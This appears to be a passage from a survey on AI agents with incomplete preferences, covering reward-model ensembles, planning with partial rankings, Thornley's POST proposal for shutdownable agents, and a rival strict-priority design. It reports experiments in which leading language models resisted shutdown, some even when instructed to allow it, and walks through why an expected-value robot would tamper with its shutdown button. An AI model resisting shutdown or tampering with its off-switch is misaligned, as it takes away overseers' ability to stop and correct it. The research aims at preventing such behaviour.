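The robot can discard C and D and needs help only to choose between A and B. A third model at 0.5 would change nothing. But a model at 0.3 would undo the preference for A over C, because it scores A at 4.4 and C at 5. Since any one model can block a preference, the designer must choose the models carefully.

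Wang distinguishes his proposal from robust optimisation, which also allows for a range of weights but assumes that one of them is correct. The two methods can also rank options differently. A common form of robust optimisation ranks options by their lowest total over the range. It therefore places A+, whose lowest total is 5.6, above B, whose lowest is 5.2, while the ensemble leaves the two unranked.

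When the models disagree, Wang sees three ways to proceed:

- The agent can hand the choice to a person.
- It can pick arbitrarily, most likely at random. This is fast, cheap and perhaps fair, but he thinks it can be inappropriate when a lot is at stake. It also breaks the causal link between the agent's internal state and its choice, which weakens any case for holding the agent accountable.
- It can revise its own objectives until it has a preference, if anyone ever builds an agent that can do this. Its goals might then drift away from ours and become harder to track.

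It seems best for the delivery robot to hand over the choice of a policy for the season, but picking at random between two similar streets seems fine.

Wang offers the ensemble as an untested idea, and nobody seems to have built one for this purpose. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a similar system, which learned tasks from people's choices between short video clips. It trained three reward predictors, generated ten times as many pairs of clips as it needed, and showed people the pairs on which the predictors disagreed most.

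This shows that an agent can use disagreement between reward models to decide what to ask. But those reward models disagreed because they had too little data about the same judgements, and more answers should make them agree. Wang's models would have to keep disagreeing however much data they had, so an engineer would have to fix their weights in advance or find a way to train them that doesn't average out their differences.

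### Planning with an incomplete ranking

An agent can also plan from a partial ranking of goals, without any weights. Kulkarni, Fu and Topcu (2025), in *Sequential Decision Making in Stochastic Games with Incomplete Preferences over Temporal Objectives*, present a method for this in games that involve chance and an opponent with exactly opposite preferences. The designer supplies a model of the game, a list of goals and whatever comparisons between the goals they are willing to make. A goal can concern the order of events, such as delivering a parcel without first entering the school road. The agent may also be able to meet more than one goal. For example, a cleaning robot may prefer cleaning the living room to cleaning the bedroom and still have enough battery for both.

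The planner works in four steps:

1. It builds an automaton, a simple machine that keeps track of the goals the agent has met so far. The designer's comparisons give a partial ranking of the automaton's states.
2. It combines the automaton with the game, so that each state records both the situation and what the agent has achieved.
3. It gives each combined state a rank. States that no other state beats get rank 0. The planner sets those aside, gives rank 1 to the states that nothing beats among the rest, and continues until every state has a rank.
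4. It uses the ranks to look for a strategy, with the help of a standard algorithm for meeting a goal with probability one whatever the opponent does.

Kulkarni and colleagues use ranks because working with several utility functions is computationally hard in these games. They acknowledge that ranks don't capture everything in an incomplete ranking. For example, if the possible outcomes are A+, A and B, then A+ and B get rank 0 and A gets rank 1, although the robot does not rank A against B. A planner that aims for the lowest rank it can guarantee will choose B over A whenever A+ is on the list but out of reach, even though A is also permissible.

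The planner is also very cautious, because it compares strategies by their worst outcomes. A strategy that almost always leads to A but has a one-in-a-million chance of D ranks below one that always leads to C. This caution makes sense against an opponent who wants the robot to fail, but it seems excessive for a robot in ordinary traffic. Kulkarni and colleagues prove that if both players are this cautious and use the strategies the planner would choose, neither can gain by switching alone. They demonstrate the method on a drone-delivery example. It needs a complete model of the game, which isn't available for a real street.

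### Leaving pairs unranked so that people can switch the agent off

In the designs so far, the gaps in the ranking come from an unsettled trade-off. Elliott Thornley wants to create gaps deliberately, to get an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, never tries to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise does its job well.

It is difficult to design an agent that leaves its shutdown button alone, because an agent usually has a preference about being switched off. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, sets out a theorem that Thornley proved in 2024. Under six assumptions, an agent will try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen when the button is unpressed, and will try to cause the pressing if it has the opposite preference. One assumption is that the agent doesn't care about tampering with the button for its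 own sake.

Thornley's solution is a condition called Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. A trajectory is everything that happens from the start of a task until the agent shuts down. The agent may prefer one trajectory to another of the same length, but it has no preference between trajectories of different lengths.

Suppose the delivery robot will shut down either at noon or in the evening. It can first tamper with its button, which takes the time of one delivery but raises the chance of running until evening from 10% to 90%.

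| | Parcels if it shuts down at noon | Parcels if it runs until evening |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the button alone | 4 | 9 |
| Tampers with it | 3 | 8 |

An ordinary robot that maximises its expected number of parcels will tamper, because tampering raises that number from 4.5 to 7.5. A robot that satisfies POST has no preference between the columns. It leaves the button alone because doing so delivers one more parcel within each column. This comparison works like Pareto dominance, with each possible length as an objective.

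POST requires the robot to leave 4 parcels by noon and 9 by evening unranked, however much one of them improves. Indifference would not meet this requirement, because a robot that was indifferent between the two would prefer 10 by evening to 4 by noon, and would then have a reason to extend its day.

POST is a condition on trajectories, but the decision to tamper is a choice between lotteries, so Thornley (2025) adds further conditions in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*. According to a later paper, *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, POST and these conditions imply that the agent never accepts a loss to change the chances of different trajectory lengths. But if tampering involved no loss, the two rows of the table would be the same and the robot would have no reason to leave the button alone. The proposal also requires the gaps in the agent's preferences to persist through later choices,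 which is the problem of trammelling discussed earlier.

### Training agents not to care about length

To train such agents, Thornley and his colleagues use a reward that shrinks when the agent keeps choosing the same trajectory length. The agent gets the most reward by doing well at each length and varying the length at random. They measure the agent's neutrality and usefulness. Neutrality is highest when every available length is equally likely. With two lengths, an even split scores 1 and a 90–10 split about 0.47. Usefulness compares what the agent collects with the most it could have collected in the same time. If half of a robot's days are short and half are long, and it delivers 3 of a possible 4 parcels on short days and all 9 on long days, it scores 0.875.

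*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* reports the first experiments, in which simple agents collected coins on small grids and could press a button to make the game longer. The agents learned to be both useful and neutral. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (2026), Cullen, Garland and colleagues then used neural networks. On new grids, their agents scored higher on Usefulness than ordinary agents, by 11% with one learning algorithm and 18% with another.

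Cullen and colleagues also fine-tuned language models and tested them on a kind of choice that was not in their training, in which the models could give something up to influence when shutdown happened.

| | Average chance of paying | Share of prompts where paying was the likeliest choice |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before training | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Qwen, after training | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| Llama, before training | 0.42 | 0.53 |
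| Llama, after training | 0.23 | 0.00 |

These results bear on the earlier doubt that an agent might choose at random in training and still pay to get its way elsewhere. The training carried over to the new situation, roughly halving the chance of paying, but an agent that met Thornley's condition would never pay. A model with a 30% chance of paying on each of ten separate occasions would pay at least once about 97% of the time. A model that always took its most likely option would almost never pay, but it would probably not choose between lengths at random either. This is early evidence from small models. Another version of the paper lists four different language models, including gpt-oss-20b.

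### What the missing preference costs

Thorstad objects that agents trained in this way incur a "safety tax" in lost performance. In the parcel example, an ordinary robot that could freely extend its day would deliver 9 parcels. A neutral robot would choose the short day half the time and the long day half the time, and would average 6.5. Both would get full marks for Usefulness, because each delivers as many parcels as possible given the length of its day. Even if the long day allowed 900 parcels, the neutral robot would still stop at noon half the time.

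He compares the neutral agent to a man who reasons that, whether or not he goes to jail, he'll be better off if he hasn't paid his taxes. The man forgets that not paying makes jail more likely. The agent likewise ignores its own influence on how long it runs.

The design is meant to ignore that influence, so the objection is about how much is lost by ignoring it. Thorstad reports that Cullen and colleagues know their measure leaves this loss out. The loss may be small for a robot whose working hours other people set, but it could be large for one that has to keep itself running. If a flat battery counts as the end of a trajectory, the robot has no reason of its own to recharge.

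Whether the drawbacks are worth accepting depends on how strongly agents would otherwise resist shutdown. Thorstad describes an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which thirteen leading models worked through maths problems and learned partway that asking for the next one would shut them down. The three most capable models resisted 88% to 95% of the time. When the user's message told them to allow the shutdown, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. A DeepMind team found that explaining how to comply eliminated resistance in three models.

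Thorstad concludes that these results provide little evidence about whether an agent would resist shutdown when a catastrophe was at stake. But Benavoli and colleagues point out that, in the same experiment, most models resisted more when the instruction was in the system prompt, which should take precedence, than when it was in the user's message. Clear instructions seem to help a lot, but a designer can't yet rely on them.

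### Putting the shutdown instruction first

Benavoli and colleagues propose a complete ranking instead. They begin with a utility that sums two scores, one for the task and one for following the shutdown instruction. Suppose the robot loses 100 points for evading a shutdown and earns 1 point for each parcel it delivers. It will evade the shutdown if doing so lets it deliver 101 more parcels, and a larger penalty only raises that number.

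They therefore give the current instruction strict priority and use the number of parcels only to break ties. No number of parcels can justify carrying on after someone says "shut down", and shutting down after someone says "carry on" is also a violation. Benavoli and colleagues note that a preference that depends on the instruction in this way is hard to learn from preference data.

This design avoids Thorstad's tax, because the robot can still value a long day when nobody tells it to stop. It also gives the robot a reason to obey, while POST only removes a reason to resist.

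But the complete ranking can bring back a motive to influence whether people press the button. If following either instruction counts equally, then shutting down as instructed after 4 parcels ties at the first level with carrying on as instructed and delivering 9. The number of parcels breaks the tie, so the robot would rather be told to carry on and has a reason to influence what people say. To prevent this, the designer would have to give the same strict priority to leaving people's decisions alone.

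Strict priority is also awkward when the robot can only change the odds, as in the earlier example of a fatal accident. If checking its radio link once more makes the robot slightly less likely to miss an instruction, strict priority puts that check ahead of every delivery. The designer could ignore very small differences, but would then have to choose a threshold. POST has a related problem, because it gives the robot no reason to keep the radio working. A designer might want to combine the two, giving strict priority to an instruction once it arrives and having no preference about when it arrives, but nobody has shown that this works.

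### Delay, unresolved cases and tie-breaks

The most common objection to leaving trade-offs open is that it slows the agent down. Wang agrees that a car would be useless and dangerous if it handed every hard choice to its driver, and he recommends the ensemble mainly for decisions that are neither frequent nor urgent. Delay is a smaller problem if people choose a policy in advance, as with the livers. POST adds no delay, because the agent simply picks an option.

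Another worry is that too many cases will stay unresolved, which depends heavily on how much the designer is willing to rule out. Suppose the difference between two options is equally likely to point in any direction on a graph of speed against safety. Dominance alone then leaves half of all pairs unranked. If the designer allows only weights on speed from 0.4 to 0.6, the share falls to about one in eight, and with weights from 0.45 to 0.55 it falls to about one in sixteen. A robot that faced 1,000 such choices a day would still have about 126 open cases with the wider range. The figure could be higher in practice, because the options worth considering are usually near the frontier, where the faster option tends to be less safe. The robot would have to ask only about the choices with the largest consequences and settle the rest by some rule.

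The most serious objection is to that rule. Suppose the ensemble returns A and B, and the program runs whichever comes first in the list. The robot will then follow A every day, just as it would with a fixed weight of 0.6, though nobody decided that it should. Choosing the safer option or picking at random would at least be a deliberate rule, but it would still determine how the town's streets are used.

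Even with a fixed tie-break, a robot that keeps the trade-off open has the advantage that it can record when its weights did not settle a choice. A robot with a single weight has no such cases to record. The record is useful only if someone with the authority to change the rule reads it.
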